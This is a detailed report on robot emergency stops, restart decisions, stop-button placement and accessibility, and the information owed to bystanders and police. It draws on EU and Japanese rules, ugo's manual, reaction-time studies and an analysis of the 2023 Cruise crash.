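Suppose the 40-kilogram delivery robot has stopped with a locked wheel on the pedestrian's foot. Dragging the robot along the pavement would take about 275 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, and would scrape the wheel across the foot. Lifting one side would take about 200 newtons, the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase, and would raise the wheel straight off the foot. Two passers-by could do this if the robot had handholds.

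Dragging a 300-kilogram warehouse robot with locked wheels would take about 2,100 newtons of force, too much for one or two people. The robot needs a brake release that works without power, or a place to put a jack. Robot arms need a release too, because a joint brake that holds the arm up also keeps it pressed against a trapped person. Rescuers have to support the arm before releasing the brake, because it can drop.

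An emergency stop alone does not make it safe to reach inside the robot, because the robot's circuits may still carry voltage. The European Union requires a means of isolating the machine from every energy source, with a lock if reconnection could endanger people. A rescuer can then lock the switch and keep the key. Isolation may also shut down the cameras and radio, so it makes little sense when rescuers only need to lift a wheel.

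Sometimes rescuers can free a trapped person only by running the robot's motors, for example when a gripper with a self-locking gear has closed on a wrist. The robot's scanner might block this movement because it detects the person. The Regulation allows special modes for work with a protective device switched off. In these modes, dangerous functions may run only while the operator keeps pressing a control, and the machine must run under reduced-risk conditions. In a rescue, the operator could move the gripper a few millimetres at a time while talking to the trapped person.

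Manufacturers must also give instructions for accidents, breakdowns and safe unblocking, and provide special tools where appropriate. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023), a guide from the European standards bodies, the duty to explain the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons" is new, as is the requirement that machines people enter have openings large enough for rescue equipment. These additions are useful, but the instructions go to the buyer, who may not be nearby when a robot stops on the pavement.

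### What works on ugo during an emergency stop

ugo, a Japanese company, makes wheeled robots that staff can operate remotely. In ugo's *For your safety*, part of its online manual, the company sets out what each function does after somebody presses the emergency stop.

| Function | During the emergency stop | Effect on people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, microphone and recording | Keep working | The operator can see and hear the scene |
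| Speaker | Carries the operator's live voice, but no stored or typed messages | The operator can talk to somebody who is trapped |
| Driving, commands and stored routines | Stop at once and stay blocked | Nobody can drive the robot remotely |
| Wheel brakes | Release | People can push the robot, but it may roll down a slope |
| Arms (Pro model) or telescopic pole (mini model) | Lose their holding force and fall | They can hit or pinch somebody |
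| Body lift (Pro model) | Stops and holds its height | The body does not sink |

A stopped robot should keep its cameras and voice link on while its movement is blocked. The operator can then ask a pedestrian whose foot may be trapped whether it is free, but cannot drive the robot by mistake. Warnings on the robot's face and the operator's screen show why the robot won't respond.

Releasing the brakes is harder to judge. It makes the robot easy to push off a foot or out of a doorway, but ugo warns that the robot may roll away on an incline. Letting an arm or pole fall is a worse choice, because pressing the button then endangers anyone underneath. European rules require designers to pay particular attention to preventing moving parts from falling.

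To return the robot to normal, the user turns the switch clockwise until it pops out. The Pro's arm then regains its holding force and moves to its standby position, while the mini's pole lowers to 580 millimetres. Releasing the switch therefore moves the arm or pole right beside the user, even if the wheels stay still. Neither recovery step includes a check for people near the arm or pole. A separate command for this movement would take the user a few seconds.

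ugo also tells users to run stored routines from the first command. Starting halfway can produce movements that the routine's author did not intend, and the robot may hit something. An operator who wants to continue from the point of the stop has to check the surroundings first.

### What a remote supervisor may do

A remote supervisor often has to decide whether a stopped robot may move, with less information than the people beside it. Annex III, section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation covers this role for autonomous mobile machinery. The surveillance is remote and need not be permanent. The supervisor receives information and alerts, but can only stop or start the machine or move it to safety.

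The information must give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may give orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area and the protective devices are working. The machine must perform its safety functions even when following a remote order, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

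In the case of the trapped foot, these conditions rule out moving the robot remotely if the cameras don't show the wheel or the collision has broken the scanner. The supervisor can keep the robot still, talk to the pedestrian and send help. This is the right result provided that help comes quickly, and it is a strong reason to install a camera that shows the wheels.

The limits do not forbid remote driving. The Regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and separate rules require enough visibility for the driver to operate the machine in complete safety. A provider could therefore let a supervisor hand over control to a remote driver if the robot meets both sets of requirements.

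Since 1 April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has had rules for small remote-controlled vehicles, including pavement delivery robots. In a November 2024 circular, the Shimane Prefectural Police explain that a robot is remotely operable only if the operator can control it in practice, including driving it forwards and backwards, stopping it, changing its speed and turning it. Being able to pause it from a distance is not enough. The definition excludes a robot whose program makes every movement, with no way for a person to operate it remotely. The robot may use automatic braking and avoidance as an aid.

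In one of the circular's examples of police instructions, a robot has stopped halfway across a road, and an officer can tell the operator to complete the crossing or turn back. An operator with only a pause button could not follow either instruction. Officers can give the instruction by telephone or through the robot's audio link.

According to the Japanese government's summary of the amendment, police may also stop or move the robot without the operator to prevent danger. The Shimane police explain that officers need this power when, for instance, the robot has lost its connection and nobody can control it, which is one reason the law requires a stop button. The button must stop the motor at once, but its requirements don't mention the brakes, so an officer who presses it could leave the robot locked in the middle of the road.

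After a violation, the prefectural authorities can also order the provider to suspend remote operation until it has taken corrective measures. The provider then no longer decides alone whether to restart.

The European rule guards against someone moving a robot without seeing it properly, while the Japanese rule guards against a robot that nobody can move. To cover both risks, pavement robots need full remote control and a ban on using it without an adequate view.

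### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A driverless car in San Francisco made the decision to move again by itself, with terrible results. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran a taxi service. A human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's data gave this sequence:

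| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, while braking |
| 0.2 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The car's traction control reacts as her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a fault mode, which makes it stop |
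| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres from its first stop |

The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second, then moved again and reached 12 kilometres per hour with the pedestrian underneath it. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was after some types of collision and to pull over after others. The pedestrian was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side. It therefore had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so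 the design was inadequate.

Such a manoeuvre aims for a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this condition does not guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling over protects people in other vehicles and clears the road, but any movement is dangerous for somebody under the car.

A simple comparison shows how certain the software would have had to be. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car, H the harm of dragging them, and W the expected harm of waiting in the lane for a remote assistant. Moving is the better choice only if

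p × H < W

If dragging somebody is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a minute, the car should move only if the probability of dragging somebody is below 0.1%. A car that has hit an object it can't identify, seconds after losing track of a pedestrian, has no basis for putting the probability that low.

The car also relied on the sensors that had just misjudged the collision. A side camera captured her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise what they meant. A much cruder check, which compared wheel speeds, finally stopped the car. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. A robot restarting after a collision should likewise halt at any unexpected resistance.

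Koopman recommends locating every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be under the vehicle, before it moves, and waiting briefly for remote assistance. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Eight minutes after the collision, emergency responders asked the remote assistants to keep the car in place while responders freed the pedestrian, whereas a latched stop would have kept it in place from the start.

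A short wait was the better choice even for Cruise, which had reasons to keep its cars moving. Its stranded taxis had blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. A stationary car in a traffic lane can also cause another crash. The case for waiting is stronger still for a slow robot on a pavement.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and introduced a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), stated in its recall notice that additional movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had gone out of business by the time the agency closed its investigation.

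The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that the law firm behind the commissioned report had both Cruise and its parent, General Motors, as clients, and that the report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two companies (Smith, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the companies as favourably as possible. Its sequence of movements is still convincing because it comes from recorded data and is damaging to Cruise.

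### What to restore in a robot that learns

Cruise searched driving data and ran simulations for about three weeks before it found out when the fault could recur. Its driverless cars in California kept operating with the same software until the state suspended their permits on 24 October. When the fault is in an AI model that a whole fleet shares, deciding whether one robot is safe to restart also means deciding whether the others are safe to run.

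After a restart, a learning robot's plan, memory or model can still contain the cause of an accident. The plan is the easiest to deal with, since the software should delete it after every emergency stop anyway. But restarting the task from the first step, as ugo recommends for its stored routines, can also go wrong. For example, a robot that stopped after filling half a cup would overfill it. A learning robot should instead reassess the scene and propose a new plan, which the operator can approve.

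A stopped robot's memory may contain maps, notes about rooms, and habits picked up from users. A wrong entry can cause the same accident again, as Cruise's mislabelled lane edge could have done. Erasing everything would remove the error but also destroy evidence and useful knowledge, such as the position of a glass door. The provider should copy the memory first, then remove the suspect entries or restore a copy from before the trouble began.

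Restoring an earlier version of the model is often the right response to a bad update. If the fault is older than the update, however, restoring that version will not remove it and may bring back problems that the update had fixed. Cruise's remedy was a new version. A robot that keeps adjusting its model while it works has no earlier version to restore unless somebody saves copies.

The Machinery Regulation helps to establish what software a robot was running. A machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it. Logs of interventions and new safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. But these logs are only for proving compliance when an authority requests them, so a provider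 that wants to diagnose its own robots should keep separate records.

The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes a machine makes while learning. It must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" to maintain its inherent safety. Correction could include restoring an earlier model, but the Regulation does not require manufacturers to offer that option.

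The person at the scene is best placed to decide whether people are clear of the robot, and the provider is best placed to decide whether this robot should return to work. The manufacturer should decide which model version is fit for use, because it has the tests and the data from other robots. The robot's AI can supply logs and suggest a cause, but it should not approve its own restart, because the decision would then depend on a model that may be faulty. If the provider cannot find the cause and the manufacturer has not answered, the robot should stay out of service.

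A short test drive is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed, because a robot that misjudges one kerb in a hundred will still pass ten test turns in a row about nine times out of ten. The provider should also replay the recorded sensor data through the corrected software and limit the robot's speed for its first days back in operation.

### An exit state for each task

Many difficult recoveries begin with a robot that stopped at a bad moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should therefore define approved exit states: conditions that a robot moves to when it loses permission to continue. Physical actions are not atomic, meaning that they can end halfway, and halfway may be dangerous. Exit states for everyday tasks could look like this:

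| Situation | Problem if the robot simply freezes | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring hot water | The water keeps flowing | Turn the kettle upright, then hold it still |
| Lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air | Lower the patient slowly onto the bed |
| Crossing a road | The robot blocks traffic | Continue to the nearest kerb |
| Carrying boxes through a fire exit | The robot blocks the way out | Clear the exit, then park |
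| Any task, after hitting a person | None, unless the robot is pressing on them | Stay put until somebody has checked |

A robot can lose permission to continue a task even when there is no fault or hazard. For example, a householder may tell a cleaning robot to leave while it is holding a vase. The robot should put the vase down, but it would not be authorised to finish cleaning the shelf, even if it could do so safely.

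Factories already have some of these definitions. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, separates an orderly stop from an abort. After an abort, the machine must pass through clearing and resetting before it can start. ISA-88 provides a similar framework for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check whether these definitions cover what their robots now do.

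The proposed test withdraws permission at random moments and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. If a 20-second task contains one second in which stopping is dangerous, each random test has a 5% chance of hitting that second, and 59 tests give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Teams should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

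A general-purpose robot may attempt thousands of tasks, too many to approve one by one. Manufacturers could group them by hazard, such as hot liquids, people in the robot's grip or road crossings, and let the robot start a task outside these groups only when somebody is watching. Exponent (2026) notes that at high levels of automation, machines take over fallback actions that human operators used to handle. People then have to make more decisions in advance.

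An exit state also needs limits, because it lets the robot keep moving after it has lost permission. After somebody presses the emergency stop, any remaining movement needs a fixed time limit, as in the two-stage stop for humanoids. Cruise's pullover was a predefined exit state, and it needed to be prohibited whenever the car could not rule out a person underneath.

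## Where stop controls are placed and whether people can use them

However well the stop circuit and reset procedure are designed, people can't use an emergency stop if they can't find the button. An employer can show every factory worker where it is, but on a pavement or in a restaurant, the person in danger may be looking for it for the first time while the robot is still moving. The rules on the button's colour, height and position were developed in factories, so they only partly suit public places.

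### The rules for the button

ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, sets the physical requirements. *ISO13850*, a guide by the safety-switch maker IDEC, quotes the main ones.

| Feature | Rule in ISO 13850 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The button must be red and any background yellow, as far as practicable | Searching among other controls |
| Text | Neither the button nor its background should carry words or symbols | Hesitation by somebody who can't read them |
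| Height | A hand-operated device should be 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor | Stooping or stretching |
| Position | At each operator's station, unless the risk assessment shows no need, and wherever else that assessment requires one | Running round the machine |
| Accidental presses | Designers should prevent them by position first, and by a collar only as a last resort | Needless stops |

Emergency stop buttons usually have a mushroom head, which people can hit with a palm or a fist. The standard doesn't set a fixed number of buttons, but it gives examples of where one may be necessary, including entrances, exits and places where people load or unload the machine. Guests take plates from every side of a serving robot, so one button at the back is probably not enough.

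IDEC gives two reasons for the advice against words. People may hesitate over a word they can't read, and they probably recognise the colours faster than text. Any arrows showing how to release the button must be nearly the same colour as the button, because some people mistake them for the direction in which to operate it. This design works only for people who, like factory workers, have learned that red on yellow means stop. A tourist may not know this. The button could also be hard to see on a delivery robot painted in red and yellow brand colours.

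Shopping bags and pushchairs will bump into a pavement robot, so accidental presses of its stop button are a problem. Moving the button out of their way is better than putting a collar round it, because a collar makes the button slower to hit and easier to miss.

Someone may press the red stop button on a wireless or detachable control that isn't connected, which does nothing. ISO 13850 therefore requires makers to put a permanent stop on the machine itself and to make inactive controls recognisable, for instance with a button that changes colour when it is active, a cover that closes over it when it isn't, or a proper storage place.

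Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, which takes precedence where it differs from the general rules. The edition still current in June 2026, ISO (2014), covers personal care robots. A final draft of its replacement, which covers service robots more widely, was then in the approval phase. An earlier draft of the replacement, ISO (2024), lists ISO 13850 among the standards needed to apply it. That draft has clauses on labelling controls and preventing unintended operation and unauthorised use. It also includes a warning that standard data on how fast people move may not fit elderly people and children. The same caution would apply to the height range.

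The draft doesn't apply to toys, or to cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards. It also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so makers of pavement robots have to look elsewhere for those rules.

### Japan's rule for pavement robots

Japan requires remotely operated pavement robots to have an emergency stop and limits them to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 tall, with a top speed of 6 kilometres per hour. According to the Japanese government's summary, the stop must have a push button that people can easily operate from both the front and the rear. The button must stand out from its surroundings through a large difference in lightness, hue or saturation, and pressing it must stop the motor at once. The Shimane police add that on robots that run at night, people must be able to identify the button easily in the dark.

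Requiring a push button rules out designs in which the only stop needs a phone, a key or a password, and requiring the button to work immediately rules out software that first finishes the robot's manoeuvre or asks for confirmation.

Access from both ends matters because the robot may be driving away. A pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres per hour can't catch a robot moving at 6, and one who starts three metres behind and runs at 10 needs 2.7 seconds to reach it. Someone ahead of the robot can wait for it, but has to stay close to its path. The rule doesn't require two buttons, because one on top of a short robot could serve both ends. But on a robot of the maximum length, the middle is 60 centimetres from either end, which is a long reach for a small adult. The rule also doesn't require access from the sides, where someone squeezed between the robot and a wall would be.

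The colour requirement is looser than ISO's because it allows any colour that contrasts well. A white button on a black robot would pass. A red button on a green body of the same lightness might also pass, though many colour-blind people would struggle to see it. A difference in lightness is the safest choice because it also stays visible in poor street lighting.

If a robot travels with objects around its stop button that make it hard to press, the Shimane police can instruct the operator to clear them. Providers must report the position and shape of the stop device before they start operating, and the police check how the remote operator finds out that somebody has pressed it. Without an alert, a stopped robot could stay on the pavement, or on top of a person, until the operator noticed.

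The stop button has two official purposes. It lets the police stop a robot that has lost its connection, and it protects people if the remote function switches on by accident while the robot is travelling without remote operation. Neither purpose includes helping a pedestrian whose foot is trapped, but other people can also use a button that an officer can find quickly. Tokyo's Metropolitan Police (2023) have told the public that these robots must carry one.

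### Common designs compared

The table scores five arrangements by whether an untrained person standing nearby could stop the robot within seconds. The scores are judgements based on the designs, because no single test has timed people using all five.

| Robot | Stop control | What the person has to do | Stopped within seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm behind a fence | Fixed red buttons, plus one on the handheld control | Spot the red and yellow, and press | Yes, from outside the fence |
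| Pavement robot built to Japan's rule | Push button within reach of both ends | Get to the robot and press | Probably |
| Spot | Motor lockout button at the rear, STOP on the operator's tablet | Approach a moving robot and recognise the button | Unlikely |
| Humanoid with only a handheld stop | In the operator's hand or pocket | Shout to the operator | Only if the operator reacts |
| Home robot with only an app or voice stop | On the owner's phone, or a spoken command | Unlock somebody else's phone, or guess the command | Perhaps by voice, in a quiet room |

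Spot's lockout button mechanically disconnects motor power, and software can't turn the motors back on while the button is engaged, according to an early release (2.0) of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*. But the company meant the button mainly for making the robot safe to handle, and operators are supposed to switch the motors off with the tablet before pressing it. If somebody presses it while Spot is standing, the legs go slack and the 32-kilogram robot drops beside them.

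The same guide tells people to stay at least two metres from Spot while it is powered on, except to press the lockout or power button. Because these buttons are on the robot's body, anyone pressing them has to enter the area that the rule is meant to keep clear. Boston Dynamics also told operators to keep untrained people and children off the site, so a poor score for bystanders reflects the intended use, but it becomes a fault when the robot is taken to a public place such as a shopping centre.

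To stop the robot from the tablet, the operator must select a red STOP button and then "Confirm". The confirmation prevents an accidental tap from making the robot collapse, but it delays a deliberate stop, and ISO 13850 requires a single action. The operator can also stop the robot by pressing the physical triggers and B button together, which is quicker if they remember the combination.

A handheld stop lets the operator halt a humanoid from a distance, which is safer because the machine falls when it loses power, but everyone else depends on the operator to use it. ISO 13850 also requires a button on the humanoid's body. That button is for someone the humanoid has already grabbed or pinned, since anyone else may have to come within falling distance to press it. The standard says that pressing the button must not be hazardous, so a humanoid in a shop or restaurant should have further buttons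 outside that distance, for example on a nearby wall or counter.

Some makers offer the public a cruder way to stop a robot. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), a *Newsweek* report carried by ChinaTechNews, describes the ThreeHalves, a four-legged robot with a humanoid upper body and chainsaw attachments. Its developer, the Californian company Satyress, says that piercing the shared air reservoirs will stop the robot and that standard doorways slow it down considerably. This is useful to know, but piercing a reservoir can't replace pressing a stop button, because it requires a tool and means approaching a robot that may be carrying a chainsaw.

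### How quickly people press

The human part of the stop deserves as much testing as the electrical part. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the time a person takes into noticing the danger, deciding to press and moving the hand:

T = T_perceive + T_decide + T_move

For the hand movement they used Fitts' law, a well-tested formula from psychology:

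T_move = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. With I at 100 milliseconds, a hand 40 centimetres away takes about 0.34 seconds to reach a 4-centimetre button and 0.44 seconds to reach a 2-centimetre one. The larger button therefore saves only about a tenth of a second.

In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a palm button when it overshot its target. They reacted in about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds when it moved at 45 centimetres per second, because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, averaging 10.9 centimetres compared with 6.

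Helander and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment that was closer to a real surprise. Participants pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds, so a designer who plans for the average person will underestimate how long many others take.

*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured only how long people took to reach the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a dummy robot control, watched an industrial robot from behind a barrier and pressed stop when it moved erratically. Collins tested ten button positions and two sizes, and recorded 60 presses for each man after 20 practice stops. The men were fastest with buttons on the front and slowest with those on the top and left side. Average times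 ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on the left.

That difference is statistically reliable and is a good reason to put the stop on the front of a handheld control, but it is very small. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about nine centimetres in 0.06 seconds. If somebody spends three seconds looking for the control, the robot travels 4.5 metres.

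Under eight conditions, *CALM* (2026) asked seated participants to press a mouse button when they wanted an approaching robot to stop, and measured the distance left once it had halted. The results show how close people will let a robot come before they decide to stop it. Participants already had the button to hand, so the study did not test whether people can reach a stop control.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people stood by with red buttons. In one session, in February 2024, an arm came close to a dancer's thigh and the operator pressed her button. The arm froze with a loud clunk, and the operator said "sorry". She later reported that she hadn't been sure she had pressed it properly and had worried more about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying herself. This is one person's account, but a passer-by would have much more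 reason to hesitate than an operator who was watching intently with her hand over the button.

The model by Helander and colleagues helps to explain her reluctance. It borrows from signal detection theory, in which people press once the evidence of danger passes a threshold. In the theory's standard form, the best threshold is

β = g × (1 − p)/p

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g is the cost of a needless stop relative to the cost of a missed danger. If one movement in a thousand is dangerous and missing it is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, β is about 1. The person should then press as soon as a movement looks as typical of danger as of normal operation. If embarrassment, or a manager who hates delays, makes a needless stop feel ten times as costly, β rises to 10 and the person waits for much stronger evidence. Making needless stops cheap and blameless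 may therefore save more time than enlarging the button.

Collins and Helander's team tested 21 men in total, all of whom had practised and knew where the button was. The most important gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether an untrained bystander could find an unfamiliar control on a moving robot. A manufacturer could run such a test in a day. If 29 out of 29 untrained people stopped the robot in time, this would show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar people could. The group would need to include children, older people and people with disabilities, because the result would apply only to people like those tested.

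### Spoken and gestured stops

Shouting "stop" is quicker than looking for a button, and someone whose hands are trapped can still do it. But it works only if the robot's microphone picks up the command and its speech recognition identifies it. A shout is roughly 85 decibels at one metre and loses about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance in the open, so at four metres it is about 73 decibels, similar to a busy road. The robot's own motors may be closer to the microphone than the person is, and their noise could drown out the command.

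A more sensitive system would detect more shouts of "stop", but it would also halt the robot more often when it picked up the word in conversation, which would happen often to a pavement robot near a bus stop. The system would also need to recognise the word in several languages, and when a child or somebody in pain says it. Repeating the shout helps less than people might expect, because the noise that drowned it out the first time is usually still there.

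Gesture controls can work in noisy places, but they need a camera with a clear view. A palm raised in front of the robot may work well, but a person on the ground beside a wheel may be out of the camera's sight. The robot may also stop by mistake when somebody waves to a friend.

Studies of spoken and gestured emergency stops in realistic noise are scarce, and none of the experiments above tested either method. Both also rely on the kind of AI that may have caused the problem. They are worth adding as extra ways to trigger a stop, because stopping a wheeled robot by mistake usually does little harm, but a designer shouldn't rely on them in place of a button.

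### Children, wheelchair users and blind people

ISO's height range suits standing adults. A button at 1.7 metres is out of reach for a small child and most wheelchair users, and American accessibility rules for buildings generally set the highest reach at about 1.2 metres. A button between 0.6 and 1.2 metres high satisfies both ISO's range and the American limit, but many robots are too short to have one there. Japan's rules allow pavement robots under 50 centimetres tall if other road users can still see them. A flag might make such a robot visible enough, but it wouldn't make the button easier to reach. A mast with the button on top could make the robot visible and put the button within reach.

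Wheelchair users also need the button near the edge of the robot. Their footrests touch the robot first, so they have to reach past the footrests and then across to the button. If the button is in the middle of a 120-centimetre robot, they may not reach it from either end. A button at each end, and ideally on each side, is much better.

Colour doesn't help a blind person find the stop button. A raised mushroom head is easy to recognise by touch, but feeling for it along a moving robot risks trapped fingers. Putting the button in the same place on every model would shorten the search, and a steady sound from the button after a collision could guide the person's hand. A voice stop is most valuable for blind people, although it can fail in noisy places.

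Children are the hardest case because they are the most likely to press the stop button for fun and among the least able to get away from a robot. A cover that keeps them from playing with the button would also keep them from using it when they are in danger. For a slow wheeled robot, it is better to let children press the button and accept the extra stops.

### Open to everyone or reserved for staff

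A stop button that anybody can press is open to pranks. If strangers pressed the button on each of a company's 100 delivery robots once a week for fun, and a technician needed 45 minutes to reach and reset each robot, the resets would take 75 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. A thief could also press the button to stop the robot before breaking into its cargo box. If someone pressed it while the robot was crossing a road, the robot would be left in traffic.

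Reserving the stop for staff avoids these problems, but then a person caught under a wheel can't use it. There may be no staff within a kilometre, and the connection to the operator may have failed, which is the case the Japanese rule was written for. Restricting the button also mostly benefits people other than those who would get hurt.

There is less reason to restrict access to the emergency stop than there seems to be, because a bystander can already stop most of these robots by standing in front of them. Japan even requires pavement robots to give way to pedestrians. A thief therefore gains little from the button, but a prankster can use it to keep the robot stopped after walking away, because the emergency stop stays engaged until it is reset. The extra disruption from letting anyone press the button comes mainly from this reset, and the provider can reduce it by keeping technicians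 nearby. Cameras and a live voice that keep working after the button is pressed should also deter some pranksters.

Making the stop button harder to use is a poor way to save that money. If people had to hold it down for two seconds to confirm the stop, they would have to run alongside the moving robot. Requiring a code or a staff card would be worse. Restrictions belong on resetting the robot, driving it and unlocking its cargo box.

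Humanoids are a harder case, because a prankster who triggers a sudden power cut can make the robot fall on somebody. This is a reason to make the public button start a two-stage stop and to keep crowds outside falling distance. A humanoid that a stranger cannot stop safely is too dangerous to use around the public.

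## What users, bystanders and authorities must be told

Users, bystanders and authorities need different information at different times. Suppose a stock robot in a supermarket pins someone against a freezer. A customer may leave the red stop button alone because they think only staff can touch it, when in fact anyone may press it. A cashier may know about the button but not that pressing it makes the robot's arm drop. A police officer who arrives later may not know whom to call.

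| Moment | Audience | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Buyers and staff | Where the stops are, what may still fall, roll or stay powered afterwards, how to free a person and how to restart |
| During use | Bystanders | That they may stop the robot, how to do it, whether it could move again by itself, and whom to call |
| Before and during use | Police and rescuers | Who runs the robot, how to reach the remote operator, how the stop works and how much the robot weighs |
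| After a fault or update | Staff and operators | Which stop has failed or changed, on which robots, and what to do in the meantime |

### Before the robot is switched on

Buyers can guess that a red button stops the robot, but not what happens next. A humanoid may fall over, a ugo robot drops its arms, and a gripper may stay closed on somebody's wrist. The instructions should list these effects next to the picture of the button. If the effects are listed only in the maintenance chapter, staff may stand under the robot's arm before they learn that it can drop.

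The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires instructions to describe the procedures for accidents and rescue, the risks that remain after all protective measures, and the conditions in which the machine stays stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns. For a humanoid, the stability conditions should cover a loss of power. But the general list of contents doesn't mention the emergency stop, so a manufacturer could cover everything on it without explaining what the emergency stop does to the robot's arms.

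Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must describe any special procedure the tests require. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. For example, if the instructions tell people to stay two metres away from a robot, an advertisement should not show children next to it.

Manufacturers may supply the instructions digitally under certain conditions:

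- They must mark on the robot how to find the instructions, or put this on the packaging or in an accompanying document if the robot has no room.
- Users must be able to print and save the instructions, so that they can read them during a breakdown.
- The instructions must stay online for the robot's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years.
- A buyer who asks for paper at the time of purchase must get it free within a month.

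The rule on saving a copy also covers instructions built into the machine's software. Without this rule, if a robot displayed its manual only on its screen, no one could read the rescue instructions when the power was off.

If non-professionals could foreseeably use the robot, the manufacturer must supply the essential safety information on paper, even if nobody asks for it. But the Regulation treats anyone who uses a machine at work as a professional user, including a cashier on their first day with a robot. So a shop should ask for the paper version when it buys the robot, and keep a page on stopping and rescue where staff can reach it.

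### What a bystander can take in

Bystanders never see the instructions, so any information they need must be on the robot or audible from it. The European Union prefers symbols to words for warnings on machines. An unsupervised machine must warn people by sound or light if a fault in it may endanger them. Remote-controlled machines that could hit or crush somebody need a way to signal their movements or protect people.

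Mobile machines must also show their weight in kilograms, which helps passers-by judge whether they can lift the robot off someone.

The rules on contact details are less helpful in an emergency. The manufacturer must give a postal address and a digital contact, such as a website or email address, on the robot if possible. The rules do not require a staffed phone line, and the manufacturer may not be the company running the robot. A bystander needs the service provider's phone number and a short number that identifies the robot.

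Both should be large. A person with normal sight can just make out characters one centimetre tall from about seven metres away, so if a robot drives off at 6 kilometres per hour, somebody standing still has about four seconds to read them. Characters three centimetres tall extend this to about twelve seconds.

Bystanders also need to know whether the robot is running, has paused or is waiting for a reset. A robot that has paused for an obstacle may start moving again by itself, but it looks the same as one with a latched emergency stop, which holds until someone resets it. The robot should therefore clearly signal a latched stop with a light, a sound and words on a screen.

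Under the Regulation, if a machine can start when nobody at the controls can check that people are clear, it must normally give a warning first and leave them time to get away. For mobile machinery this duty applies only to reversing, which leaves a gap when a robot is about to move forward. A designer should still make a robot signal before it moves off after a long stop, but people in a busy shop would soon ignore a beep before every small movement.

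Manufacturers can cheaply test whether people understand a light or symbol. Under ANSI Z535.3, the American standard for safety symbols, a symbol passes a comprehension test if at least 85% of answers are correct and no more than 5% are dangerously wrong, such as taking "waiting to move" for "safe to touch". If 59 people take the test and none makes the dangerous mistake, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar people would. Participants should see the robot for a few seconds, without a legend, as they would in a shop.

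### Japan's filing and marking scheme

In Japan, a provider must notify the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the local police, at least a week before running a pavement robot remotely on public roads. The Kagoshima police explain that the person controlling the robot is not beside it, so officers need to know beforehand where that person works and how to reach the provider.

The Nagasaki police have published a completed sample of the form, which asks for the following:

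| Item | What the provider files |
|---|---|
| Provider | Name, address, telephone number and representative |
| Area of use | The streets where the robot will run |
| Remote operation | Address and telephone number of the control site |
| Organisation | Staffing, each person's role and a table of responses to emergencies |
| Load | People or goods, and how the provider keeps them from falling |
| Emergency stop | Its position and shape, with drawings or specifications that show how to operate the main safety devices |
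| Robot | Size, motor and top speed |

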